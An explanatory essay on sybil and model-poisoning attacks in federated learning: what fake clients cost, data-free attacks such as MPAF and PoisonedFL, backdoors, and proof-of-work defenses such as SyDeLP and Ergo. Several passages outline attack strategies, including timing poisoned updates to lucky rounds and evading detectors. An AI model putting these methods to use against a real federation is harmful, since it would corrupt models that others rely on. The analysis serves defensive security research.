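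## How many fake clients does an attack need, and what do they cost?

Most aggregation rules work better when fewer clients are malicious, so a federation's safety depends partly on how many identities an attacker can afford. At one dollar per identity, controlling half of a federation costs 10,000 dollars if it has 10,000 honest clients and a billion dollars if it has a billion honest phones. Much of the disagreement among researchers about whether poisoning is a practical threat seems to arise because they have different federations in mind.

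### Counting the sybils

When every client has equal weight, $s$ sybils and $h$ honest clients give the attacker a share of $b = s/(s+h)$. Solving for $s$ gives the number of sybils that an attacker needs for a given share:

$$s = \frac{bh}{1-b}$$

Multiplying $s$ by the price of one identity gives the cost of the attack.

The table below applies this to two federations and two prices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) puts the Gboard keyboard at about a billion installations and the price of a physical device that an attacker could use at about 25 dollars. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) assumes that control of one device in a botnet, a network of hacked machines, costs one dollar. At that price, the cost in dollars equals the number of sybils.

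| Sybil share | Sybils among 10,000 honest clients | Cost at 25 dollars each | Sybils among 1 billion honest clients | Cost at 25 dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 250 | 1 million | 25 million |
| 1% | 101 | 2,525 | 10.1 million | 253 million |
| 10% | 1,111 | 27,775 | 111 million | 2.8 billion |
| 30% | 4,286 | 107,150 | 429 million | 10.7 billion |
| 50% | 10,000 | 250,000 | 1 billion | 25 billion |

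For a given share of sybils, the attack's cost rises in proportion to the number of honest clients, so a large user base is a defense. The cost rises faster than the share, because every sybil also adds to the total number of clients. Raising the share fivefold, from 10 to 50 percent, takes nine times as many sybils.

The figures for the large federation probably overstate the cost, because $h$ should count only the honest clients that compete with the sybils for places. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time and the attacker's software always reports that it is available, the attacker needs only a tenth as many sybils. $h$ is also smaller for a task that involves few users. If an operator trains a separate model for a language with 10,000 users, the left half of the table applies, however many people have installed the app.

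### Lucky rounds

When the server selects clients at random, the sybils' share of a round matches their share of the federation only on average. Suppose 30 percent of the clients are sybils and the server draws 50 clients. On average it draws 15 sybils. The probability that it draws at least 26, a majority, is

$$\sum_{k=26}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{50-k} \approx 0.0009$$

The probability of a sybil majority in a single round is only 0.0009, but training may take 1,000 rounds. The probability of at least one sybil majority over those rounds is $1-(1-0.0009)^{1000}$, or about 60 percent. The median can also fail when sybils make up exactly half of a round's clients, and including those rounds raises the probability to about 91 percent.

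An attacker can exploit this because it knows how many of its sybils the server has picked for each round. It can have them train honestly until a round in which they probably hold a majority, and only then send poisoned updates. Before that round, a defense that compares clients' histories would have no suspicious behavior to detect. Later rounds of honest training may repair the damage, but not if the poisoned round comes near the end of training.

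The operator can respond by drawing more clients. With 100 clients per round instead of 50, the chance of a sybil majority over 1,000 rounds falls from about 60 percent to about 0.9 percent. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a general rule for how large the sample should be. For a malicious share $b$ below one half and $T$ rounds, the malicious clients stay below half of every round with probability at least $p$ if the server draws

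$$\hat n = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{-\ln\left(4b(1-b)\right)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients per round. (This is a simplified form of their expression.) The last column of the next table gives this number for 1,000 rounds and a probability of 99 percent.

| Sybil share | Chance of a sybil majority in one round of 50 | Chance over 1,000 rounds | Sample size that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
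| 10% | negligible | negligible | 28 |
| 20% | 0.0000005 | 0.05% | 60 |
| 30% | 0.0009 | about 60% | 150 |
| 40% | 0.057 | nearly 100% | 634 |

The formula can require a server to draw more clients per round than it needs. When Allouah and colleagues trained a handwriting model for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, a robust rule failed if the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, but the formula would have required 57. They also show that, for a fixed malicious share, a server that draws far fewer clients than the formula requires is likely to have problems whichever rule it uses.

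A larger sample requires more communication and computing time, and the required sample size grows without limit as $b$ approaches one half. More basically, the operator must know an upper bound on $b$ to use the formula, and no such bound exists if registration is free.

### What an identity costs on the open market

When an operator asks new users only for a working phone number, the price of an identity is easy to look up. Many websites sell text-message verifications, which let a buyer register an account with the seller's phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily prices of these verifications across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

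The average price over the year to July 2025 was 0.26 dollars in the United States, 0.10 in the United Kingdom and 0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. It was 4.93 dollars in Japan and 3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers need photo identification. At these prices, the 4,286 sybils that make up 30 percent of the smaller federation would cost about 1,100 dollars in the United States and about 21,000 in Japan, nearly twenty times as much.

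Sellers use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so each buyer pays only a fraction of what the card costs. But some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent of the time with another, largely because of virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, a success rate of 21 percent means each working account costs almost five times the price of one attempt.

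Sellers keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and the United Kingdom, enough to attack a federation of 10,000 clients but far fewer than the hundreds of millions in the right half of the first table. Prices also seem to rise with demand. In the month before national elections, they rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram accounts and 15 percent for WhatsApp accounts.

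Besides an account, a fake client needs something to run the training software or imitate it. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that free programs can emulate several Android phones on one computer and give the attacker full control of each. Device attestation is meant to reject such emulators. If it works, it would raise the price of a fake client toward that of a physical phone.

### Attacks by fake clients

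Emulated phones have no users and therefore no genuine training data. Researchers call them fake clients, in contrast to compromised clients, which are real devices that an attacker has taken over. The lack of data is a handicap because many attacks start with an honest update, computed from genuine data, and distort it as far as the aggregation rule allows.

Cao and Gong showed that fakes can do without data. In their attack, MPAF, the attacker picks a model with random parameters, $w'$, which is useless at the task. In each round the fake clients send

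$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a large number. Every fake update therefore pulls the shared model toward the useless one. With 1,000 genuine clients, ten fakes reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. Against the trimmed mean, 100 fakes lowered accuracy by 32 percent on a dataset of shopping records, and 250 fakes lowered it by 49 percent. The server knew the exact number of fakes in each round and trimmed accordingly. Cao and Gong call these attacks 10 and 25 percent because they divide the fakes by the genuine clients. As shares of all clients, they are 9 and 20 percent.

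In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that MPAF's updates keep changing direction under a defense. In each round, the attacker reverses the direction in which it pushes more than 35 percent of the parameters, so much of the damage cancels out. To fix this, the attacker in their own attack, PoisonedFL, decides at random at the start whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps to that choice throughout training. After each stretch of rounds, the attacker uses a statistical test to check whether the shared model has moved in the chosen direction. If not, the defense is probably filtering the updates out, so the attacker makes them smaller.

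PoisonedFL needs no data and no knowledge of the defense. Xie and colleagues report that it broke eight defenses, often leaving the model no better than random guessing. They also designed a detector for clients whose updates always push in the same direction, then evaded it by randomly flipping a few directions in each round. One of the defenses, FLCert, guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given number of malicious clients, but they note that the accuracy guaranteed by this type of defense drops to zero once that number is moderate. An attacker who can register fake clients cheaply can therefore exceed the number the guarantee covers.

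*XFED* (2026) also finds that damage depends heavily on the number of malicious clients. It tested an attack whose malicious clients do not coordinate, in a federation of 10,000 clients that samples 1 percent of them per round. Against SignGuard, a robust aggregation rule, the attack's impact rose from 22 with 5 percent malicious clients to 73 with 20 percent, which left the model nearly unusable. At one dollar per client, the smaller attack would cost about 500 dollars and the larger about 2,000.

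### Fake, compromised and mixed attackers

Mozaffari and colleagues compared what different attackers achieve for the money they spend. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, spread over 1,000 clients, for 2,000 rounds with 25 clients per round. Some attackers used only fake clients running MPAF, and others used only compromised clients. A third group compromised a few genuine clients, trained an image generator on those clients' images, and gave the generated images to many fake clients. The fake clients could then estimate what honest updates look like and send the most harmful update that the aggregation rule would let through.

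The next table shows the model's accuracy when the server used the median. Without an attack it was 76.1 percent, and random guessing would give 10 percent.

| Attacker | Cost in dollars, 10% malicious | Accuracy | Cost in dollars, 20% malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 112 | 49.0% | 251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised client plus fakes | 111 | 33.5% | 250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised clients plus fakes | 500 | 33.5% | 500 | 11.5% |
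| Compromised clients only | 10,000 | 33.1% | 20,000 | 10.6% |

For a 10 percent share, the attacker needs 112 fakes but only 100 compromised clients, because taking over a client also removes an honest one. Each compromised client also does more damage than a fake. A mix of the two does nearly as much damage as compromised clients alone. Adding a single compromised client to the fakes lowers accuracy by another 15 points, and replacing all the fakes with compromised clients lowers it by less than half a point more. An attacker can make up for the fakes' lack of data by using more of them. Spending 251 dollars on fakes alone does about as much damage as spending 10,000 dollars on compromised clients.

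These prices are assumptions, not measurements. Mozaffari and colleagues suppose that a hacked device costs one dollar and that one in a hundred has the target app installed, so an attacker must buy 100 devices to get one compromised client. The large gap in cost comes entirely from the second assumption. If half the hacked devices had the app, 100 compromised clients would cost 200 dollars. The price of a fake client is just as uncertain, and is based on the assumption that the operator admits any device on which the attacker installs the app.

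The ranking of the attackers seems more reliable than the dollar amounts, although the size of the gaps between them depends on the aggregation rule. Under Multi-Krum, 112 fakes lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points because the rule classified their updates as outliers, while one compromised client and 110 fakes lowered it by 35.2 points. A defense that passes a test against fakes without data may therefore fail against an attacker who has one real user's data.

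The attack takes little data. The single compromised client had one picture of an airplane and none for three of the ten classes. The image generator was essential, however. In a test with five compromised clients, fakes that used generated pictures lowered accuracy under the median by 43 points, while fakes that used copies of the real pictures lowered it by 11. Mozaffari and colleagues add that an attacker who can find suitable public data may not need to compromise any clients.

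The damage also depends on the task. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, 378 fakes lowered accuracy under median aggregation by only 2.5 points, and 850 fakes lowered it by 5.8 points. The formula at the start of this section gives the cost of a share, but the harm that share does has to be measured by experiments on the model in question.

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* describes another mixed attack, in which each malicious client creates five sybils and supplies them with altered pictures. By default, the attacker controls 20 of the 50 original clients. Adding 100 sybils raises its share to 120 of 150 clients, or 80 percent. This setup is weak evidence about attackers who start with only one or two clients.

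### The case that large deployments are already safe

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that the research literature exaggerates the danger. Many papers assume that an attacker controls 20 to 50 percent of the clients. For Gboard, 25 percent of installations would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to acquire the phones, gain deep access to each one, stay hidden from anti-malware services, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with such deep access to so many phones could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

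They propose much lower limits for cross-device federations. An attacker who can only tamper with the data on a device might reach 0.1 percent of the clients. One who breaks into the device and controls its updates might reach 0.01 percent. They based these order-of-magnitude figures on surveys and conversations with experts.

Within these limits, their simulated attacks achieved little. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1 percent of the clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, and model poisoning by 0.01 percent lowered it to 82.9 percent. The worst loss was ten points, from model poisoning on FEMNIST, although another part of the paper puts that loss at about two points. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, every attack lowered accuracy by less than one point. Norm clipping takes far less computation than the other two, so they recommend it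 as sufficient.

Random sampling helps the operator when only 0.01 percent of clients are malicious. If the server draws 50 clients per round, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client, so the shared model has plenty of time to recover in between. With a large minority of sybils, however, random sampling can overrepresent them in some rounds by chance.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it implausible that an attacker could control a participant's updates in a cross-silo federation, because banks and hospitals sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. They simulated only attacks in which users feed false data to these institutions, and found no effect even under plain averaging.

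All of this depends on their stated assumption that production systems are "adequately protected against standard attack vectors and vulnerabilities such as ...". They say that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning. Their paper therefore shows that simple aggregation rules are enough once identity checks have made fake clients expensive, not that these rules can replace the checks.

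The limits also make more sense for a billion clients than for a few thousand. At 25 dollars per device, 0.01 percent of Gboard's installations would cost 2.5 million dollars, and 0.1 percent would cost 25 million. In a federation of 10,000 clients, the same percentages are one device and ten devices, which would cost 25 and 250 dollars. An attacker would have little obvious reason to stop there. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply their percentages to federations of a thousand to ten billion clients, but an attacker's budget limits how many clients it controls, whatever the size of the federation.

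Cao and Gong object that the conclusion fails if the attacker can add fakes. In their tests, MPAF remained effective when the server drew only 1 percent of the clients per round, and norm clipping combined with the trimmed mean didn't stop it. On a dataset of clothing pictures, tuning the clipping brought accuracy under attack to 0.68 at best, compared with 0.85 without an attack. These results are compatible with the findings of Shejwalkar and colleagues because the two papers make opposite assumptions about admission. Houmansadr, who co-wrote both *Back to the Drawing Board* and the later *Fake or Compromised?*, seems to accept both results. *Fake or Compromised?* says that attackers cannot inject fakes on a large scale into applications like Gboard and Siri, but may be able to where an application relies on third-party code.

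### Backdoors with few clients

The reassuring results cover only untargeted attacks. A backdoor may need fewer clients, because it changes much less of the model's behavior.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many backdoor attacks and defenses under the same conditions, with a tenth of the clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, ten malicious clients out of 100 were enough for an attack called IBA to succeed every time under six of the seven robust rules and 61 percent of the time under the other. IBA optimizes its trigger against the shared model. Poisoning doesn't explain all of its success, because optimized triggers fooled the model up to 60 percent of the time before the attacker had sent any bad updates.

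Norm clipping stopped a fixed-trigger attack in which the malicious clients sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. When the clients spread the attack over many rounds using the same trigger, clipping only reduced the success rate from 58 to 49 percent. Clipping is therefore less effective against an attacker who can keep clients in the federation for a long time, which gives the operator a reason to charge for continued participation as well as for joining.

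A tenth of the clients is still a hundred times 0.1%, the larger of the two limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. *DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor attack by a single client that takes part only occasionally. The attacker simulates how a variety of honest clients would train, without access to their data, and looks for a trigger that works for all of them. If this result holds in large federations, charging for identities will do little against such attacks, because almost anyone can afford a single identity.

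These attacks were all simulated, but real botnets operate on social media. The University of Cambridge mentions one of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. That many fake clients would make up about a tenth of a federation with 10,000 honest clients.

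## Does proof of work price out fake clients without pricing out honest ones?

Proof of work requires a client to solve a puzzle for each identity, using a known amount of processing time. The operator needs no documents, phone numbers or payments, which makes the method attractive where nobody knows who the clients are. But computation is cheap enough that if 10,000 honest clients each solve a ten-second puzzle in every round, an attacker can match them with rented processors for about 23 dollars an hour. A well-designed puzzle mainly limits how many sybils each processor can keep active at once, which protects a very large federation far better than a small one.

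### Puzzles and delay functions

In the hash puzzle Douceur described, a client guesses inputs until the output ends in enough zeros. The guesses are independent, so an attacker can try many at once. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues measured 6.1 million hashes per second on one ordinary processor core in *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026). They estimate that a high-end graphics card is about 3,500 times as fast, and a Bitcoin mining machine about 65 million times. Hash functions that need a lot of memory narrow the gap, but attackers can still run them in parallel.

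A verifiable delay function (VDF) removes most of this advantage. It consists of a fixed number of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed it up. A common version starts with an element $g$ of a mathematical group and squares it $t$ times:

$$y = g^{2^t}$$

The designers choose groups whose size is infeasible to compute, because anyone who knew the size could take a shortcut. The solver produces the answer $y$ and a short proof that lets others check it without repeating the work. On a laptop core, Maleki and colleagues measured 9.6 seconds for 1.4 million squarings and 15 to 33 milliseconds for checking an answer. The solving time is also predictable, whereas the time to solve a hash puzzle depends on luck.

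An attacker can still buy a faster processor. Maleki and colleagues call the resulting speed ratio $A$.

| Puzzle | Attacker's hardware | Speed ratio $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Delay function | Fastest known ordinary processor | 2 to 8 |
| Delay function | Hypothetical special-purpose chip | about 28 |
| Hash puzzle | Graphics card | about 3,500 |
| Hash puzzle | Mining machine | about 65 million |

The ratio of 2 is relative to a typical desktop or laptop, and the ratio of 8 is relative to a small cloud machine close to the slowest 2 percent in public benchmarks. Maleki and colleagues assumed the figure of 28 based on a published chip design.

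### What the puzzle must be tied to

A slow puzzle does little to stop an attacker who can solve it once and reuse the answer. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) proposes SyDeLP, a protocol whose delay function takes as input the client's public key, the client's signature on its update, and the hash of the latest block in a blockchain that records the training.

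The key ties the work to one identity. Without it, an attacker could solve one puzzle per round and submit the same answer from every sybil, so a thousand sybils would take hardly more computation than one.

The block hash ties the work to the current round because nobody can predict it and start early. With only a round number, an attacker could solve the puzzles for all future rounds in advance and, given enough time, keep any number of sybils active with one processor.

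The signature ties the work to one update, so a client can't use the same proof to send different updates to different parts of the network. But this also means an honest client has to finish training before it can start the puzzle, while a fake client that sends made-up numbers can start at once. If training takes half the round, each of the attacker's processors has time for twice as many puzzles as an honest client of the same speed.

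All clients also need the same deadline, or an attacker can do the work for one identity after another. In the design for file-sharing networks that Rowaihy, Enck and colleagues propose in *Limiting Sybil Attacks in Structured P2P Networks*, a newcomer solves hash puzzles that take five minutes in total. When they simulated a network of about 8,280 honest computers, an attacker with one average computer took 77 hours to reach 10 percent of the identities. Nothing stopped it from continuing, so they required every identity to repeat the work every four hours. This capped the attacker at 48 identities, because it could complete the five minutes of work only 48 times in four hours. If everyone had to renew during the same five minutes, the attacker could keep only one identity.

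Their figures assume the attacker's computer is no faster than an average user's. If the attacker uses a graphics card 3,500 times as fast, the 77 hours shrink to about 80 seconds, and the cap rises from 48 to 168,000, about twenty times the number of honest computers.

Maleki and colleagues prove that an attacker who keeps $s$ identities active for $T$ periods must do at least $sT/A$ units of work, where one unit is the work that an honest participant does in one period. The attacker also needs about $s/A$ processors running at once. Both results assume that the puzzle is tied to the key, unpredictable, sequential and due at a common deadline, and that solving many puzzles together saves no work.

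In a test with two-second periods, one core kept 79,867 identities active when each only had to send a fresh signature, but only one when each had to compute a delay function lasting about 1.5 seconds. With the delay function, 24 cores kept 24 identities active. One core needed 970 times as long for 1,000 identities as for one, so solving them together saved almost no time. Someone may still find a mathematical shortcut, because the proof that none exists covers only attacks that ignore the specific structure of the groups.

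Puzzles that clients solve only once, when they join, don't have this effect. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline in a network without a central server, where participants vote on whether to accept a new model. Each new identity had to do five seconds of computation before it could vote. With 1,000 honest nodes and 300 sybils, the network made the right decision on 62.8 percent of the proposed models, compared with 84.2 percent when votes were weighted by each node's record of useful contributions. The weaker result is unsurprising, since one core can solve all 300 sybils' puzzles in 25 minutes. The percentages come from single runs and concern votes on finished models, so they don't show how well either method keeps poisoned updates out of training.

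### How SyDeLP works

Jia and colleagues admit that an attacker could behave well for a while to build up a good record. SyDeLP also rewards a good record, but its designers took this attacker into account when choosing the size of the reward.

SyDeLP has no central operator. Training nodes, which are the clients, train on their own data, and verifier nodes check their work and maintain the blockchain. Before training, the participants agree on the number of rounds $T$, the initial difficulty $D$ of the puzzle, an aggregation rule, and the number $\beta$ of malicious clients that the rule should tolerate. Each round then runs as follows:

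1. A client fetches the shared model and its own score $k$ from the latest block. A new client has a score of 0.
2. It trains the model on its data and signs the result.
3. It solves a delay function of difficulty $D \cdot f(k)$, where $f$ is a discount that grows with the score.
4. It sends the update, the signature and the proof to the verifier nodes before the deadline.
5. The verifier nodes discard late updates, second updates from the same key, and updates whose signature or proof is invalid or whose puzzle was too easy.
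6. They apply the aggregation rule to the remaining updates and average those it accepts.
7. They raise the score of every accepted client by 1, and lower the score of every rejected client by 1 unless it is already 0.
8. They agree on a new block containing the updates, the scores and the new model.

A client can switch to a new key at any time, but it loses its discount. SyDeLP is designed to keep the number of sybils at or below $\beta$, but Mosqueda González and colleagues say that it does not detect them. It relies on the aggregation rule to handle poisoned updates.

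### Deriving the discount

Let $P$ be the number of full-difficulty puzzles the attacker can solve in one round. Without a discount, the attacker could never have more than $P$ sybils active.

If clients get easier puzzles after their updates are accepted, an attacker's best strategy is to behave well at first. In round 1 the attacker registers $P$ sybils, which all send honest updates. The aggregation rule accepts these updates, so the sybils' puzzles become easier. The attacker uses the saved computation to register more sybils, which also behave well, and repeats this until it has enough to overwhelm the aggregation rule.

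Mosqueda González and colleagues decide how many sybils they are willing to allow by the end of training, and call this number $aP$. If the attacker can add $sP$ sybils in each round after the first, then

$$P + (T-1)\,sP = aP, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{a-1}{T-1}.$$

After $k$ rounds, the original sybils have a score of $k$ and the later arrivals have scores from $k-1$ down to 0. The discount should leave the attacker just enough computation to maintain all of them:

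$$P f(k) + sP \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i) = P$$

Dividing by $P$ gives

$$f(k) = 1 - s\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i).$$

Going from $k$ to $k+1$ adds one more term to the sum, so $f(k+1) = f(k) - s f(k) = (1-s) f(k)$. Each accepted update therefore makes the next puzzle easier by the same proportion, and since $f(0)=1$,

$$f(k) = (1-s)^k = \left(\frac{T-a}{T-1}\right)^k.$$

For example, if there are 100 rounds, $a = 2$, and an attacker can solve 20 puzzles per round, the attacker starts with 20 sybils, can add about one every five rounds, and ends with 40. An honest client whose update is accepted every time has a score of 99 in the last round, and its puzzle's difficulty has fallen to $(98/99)^{99}$, or about 37 percent, of the original. The next table shows how $a$ affects the attacker and honest clients.

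| $a$ | Most sybils if $P = 20$ | Honest client's last puzzle, relative to its first | Honest client's total work, relative to no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 61% | 79% |
| 2 | 40 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 60 | 13% | 43% |

The discount weakens security. With an aggregation rule that tolerates 40 malicious clients, a federation without discounts can withstand an attacker who solves 40 puzzles per round. With $a = 2$, it can withstand an attacker with only half as much computing power, while a model client does 37 percent less work.

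The penalty for misbehaving is also mild. If a sybil behaves well for 99 rounds and is then caught, its puzzle becomes only about 1 percent harder per round. The cap on the number of sybils still holds, but an attacker who has earned easier puzzles can keep most of that advantage while attacking.

More importantly, $P$ is an assumption. The derivation limits how many sybils an attacker can get from a given amount of computing power, but SyDeLP does not limit how much computing power the attacker can rent.

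### What the experiment measured

Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP by training a spam detector on text messages. Training ran for 100 rounds with 100 clients, 33 of them malicious. The aggregation rule, Multi-Krum, rejects the updates farthest from the others and was set to tolerate 40 malicious clients. The attackers flipped the labels of their training data, reversed the sign of their updates, or sent random numbers. For each attack, the sybils sent either identical or varied updates.

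Of the three defenses compared in these cases, SyDeLP most often produced a final model about as good as one trained without an attack. MAB-RFL worked only against identical sybils, and SybilWall did not reliably stop any of the poisoning.

No defense stopped varied label flipping. The F1 score, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of spam warnings that are correct, was almost zero. Mosqueda González and colleagues suspect that similarity measures cannot recognize flipped labels when there are only two classes, or perhaps when the data is text. The malicious share was well within what Multi-Krum is supposed to tolerate, so even a puzzle that kept the number of sybils at 33 would not have protected the model.

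The experiment fixed the number of attackers at 33 however much work the puzzles took, and $a$ played no role, so it did not test whether puzzles keep sybils out. It tested Multi-Krum, and the results would presumably have been the same if the puzzles had taken no work. Mosqueda González and colleagues left the blockchain and the worst-case attack for future work.

A longer version of the paper replaces the delay function with a "Verifiable Delay Puzzle" and adds a second dataset and a fourth type of attack, according to the abstract on Mosqueda González's website. The abstract reports better resilience to poisoning than existing defenses, but gives no measurement of how many sybils the puzzles deter.

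### Honest clients who never earn the discount

When Multi-Krum is set to tolerate 40 malicious clients out of 100, it accepts 60 updates in each round. The experiment had 67 honest clients, so even if the rule rejected every malicious update, it also had to reject 7 honest ones, which made those clients' next puzzles harder. With 100 honest clients and no attackers, it would reject 40 honest updates every round.

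The rule tends to reject the same honest clients each time, because the updates farthest from the rest tend to come from clients with unusual data. A client rejected in every round stays at a score of 0, so it solves the full puzzle each time and contributes nothing to the model. If the rejections fell on honest clients at random, they would matter little. In the experiment's setting, an honest client would then be accepted in 60 of every 67 rounds, and its puzzle would still fall to about 45 percent of the original difficulty by the end.

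By the last round, the honest client with unusual data does 2.7 times as much puzzle work as a sybil that has sent ordinary updates throughout. A hospital that treats rare diseases, or a person who writes in a minority language, might reasonably leave. The score measures how typical a client's updates are, so an attacker who can generate typical data will do well on it.

### A phone against rented servers

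The weakest device that the operator wants to admit limits how hard the puzzle can be.

Maleki and colleagues calculated what share of the active identities an attacker would hold alongside 10,000 honest participants, assuming a speed ratio of 7 for the delay function.

| What each identity must do every period | Attacker's hardware | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a message | 1 core | 89% |
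| Solve a hash puzzle | 1 graphics card | 26% |
| Solve a hash puzzle | 10 graphics cards | 78% |
| Compute a delay function | 1 core | 0.07% |
| Compute a delay function | 100 cores | 6.5% |
| Compute a delay function | 1,000 cores | 41% |

The delay function is the better puzzle, but an attacker can easily rent a thousand cores. The lowest cloud price that Maleki and colleagues found in October 2026 was about 1.6 cents per core per hour, for spare capacity that the provider can take back. To match 10,000 honest clients, an attacker needs about 1,430 cores, which cost about $23 an hour at that price and two to three times as much at regular prices.

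For a 30 percent share, the attacker needs 4,286 sybils and 613 cores. If honest clients take ten seconds to solve the puzzle and training lasts 1,000 rounds, the processor time costs about 27 dollars in total, or about 160 dollars if the provider charges for at least a minute each time. Verifying the same number of American accounts by text message would cost about 1,100 dollars, so adding the puzzle to a phone-number check would raise the price of the attack by at most about 15 percent.

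Making each sybil as expensive as a 25-dollar phone would require an impractically hard puzzle. At these prices, 25 dollars buys about 1,560 core-hours, equivalent to almost 11,000 hours on an honest client's slower processor. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 11 hours per round.

The attacker's need for many processors at once is a stronger barrier, but only in a large federation. An attacker would need more than 140 million cores to match a billion phones that all solve puzzles at the same time, which nobody could rent unnoticed, but only two cores to match ten hospitals. If only the selected phones have to solve a puzzle, the attacker needs processors just for the few sybils that the server picks, but if every phone that checks in has to solve one, most phones do the work for a round they don't join.

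Phones are probably worse off than these figures suggest. Maleki and colleagues did not test any phones, and they note that no benchmarks of delay functions on mobile processors are available. Their example is a phone three times slower than their reference machine. The operator could let the phone compute for 30 seconds instead of ten, or make the puzzle three times easier for everyone, but then an attacker could match 10,000 clients for about 8 dollars an hour. Giving easier puzzles only to phones doesn't work, because a rented server can claim to be a phone.

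Energy is a smaller problem, at least with short puzzles. Maleki and colleagues estimate that a ten-second puzzle every hour uses less than one watt-hour per day. At that rate, 1,000 rounds would use less than 42 watt-hours per client, or 420 kilowatt-hours for 10,000 clients. Google's phones train only while charging, so the puzzle would not drain their batteries, though it might heat them. Nobody has measured either effect.

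The distribution of the work is harder to defend. In the example with 4,286 sybils, the honest clients together use about 28 hours of processor time per round, while the attacker uses 1.7 hours. Honest clients must do this work even when there is no attack. An attacker with a botnet pays nothing for the computation, because the owners of the hacked devices pay for the electricity.

### Charging more during an attack

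A puzzle could be easy in normal times and become harder only when someone is registering sybils. In *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, Gupta, Saia and Young designed an algorithm called Ergo that does this, and proved that the honest participants' total work grows more slowly than the attacker's. They call the general approach resource burning, since it works with any resource that participants can verifiably use up. In its basic form, Ergo runs on a single server, as most federations do.

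Ergo requires each newcomer to solve a puzzle, which gets harder when identities join faster than usual. It estimates how often honest participants normally join, then sets the difficulty to 1 plus the number of identities that have joined in the time in which one honest newcomer would be expected. Without an attack, that number is small, so the puzzle is easy.

Suppose an attacker adds $x$ sybils for every honest newcomer. The sybils must do $1 + 2 + \dots + x$ units of work, or about $x^2/2$, while the honest newcomer does at most $x + 1$, even if it arrives last. With 100 sybils per honest newcomer, the attacker does 5,050 units of work and the newcomer at most 101.

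Ergo also has to deal with sybils that joined with little computation and stayed. Whenever the number of arrivals and departures exceeds one eleventh of the membership, the server holds a purge, in which all members must solve an easy puzzle at the same time, and removes those that fail. The attacker can keep only as many sybils as it can solve puzzles for at that moment. If the attacker has at most 1/18 of the total computing power, sybils always make up less than a sixth of the members.

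More arrivals mean more purges, and honest members have to take part in those too. Let $J$ be the rate at which honest participants join, $J_a$ the rate at which all identities join, and $c$ the average entrance price. The honest participants spend about $cJ$ on joining and, up to a constant factor, $J_a$ on purges. During a large attack, nearly all the arrivals are sybils, so the attacker spends about $B = cJ_a$. Ergo's pricing rule makes $c$ roughly equal to $J_a/J$, so the two honest costs are equal and their sum is

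$$cJ + J_a = 2J_a = 2\sqrt{J_a \cdot cJ} = 2\sqrt{BJ}.$$

An attacker who increases its computational work 100-fold therefore increases the honest participants' work only tenfold. Gupta and colleagues also prove that no algorithm in a large class can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The method depends on estimating how fast honest participants join without knowing who is honest. Ergo waits until the membership has changed by a certain fraction, then divides the current number of members by the time this took. Because sybils make up less than a sixth of the members, a minimum share of the change must come from honest participants. In experiments on data from several real networks, the estimate was always within a factor of ten of the true rate. In simulations, Ergo used up to 100 times fewer resources relative to the attacker than earlier defenses did, and up to 1,000 times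 fewer when combined with a classifier that recognizes likely sybils.

Ergo's conditions fit a federation of phones badly. The proof assumes that all honest participants have equal computing power and that there are always at least 6,000 of them, which also rules out federations of hospitals. The most serious problem is the limit of 1/18 on the attacker's share of total computing power. Against 10,000 honest clients, an attacker whose rented cores are each 7 times as fast as a client can exceed that limit with 85 cores, for about $1.40 an hour, or with a single graphics card if the puzzles use hashing.

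An attacker can also use hard entrance puzzles to drive honest clients away. If one unit of work is a ten-second puzzle, an honest phone that tries to join while 100 sybils arrive per honest newcomer may have to compute for 17 minutes. Causing that delay takes the attacker about two core-hours, which cost 3 cents. A user whose phone heats up for a quarter of an hour may well turn the feature off, and honest participation would fall just when the operator needs it most. Gupta and colleagues leave open why honest participants would agree to solve puzzles.

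### Can training itself be the work?

Honest clients already do a lot of computation when they train. If training could serve as the proof-of-work puzzle, they would do no extra work, while fake clients that send made-up updates would have to start training. A proof of learning is a record that shows someone has trained a model.

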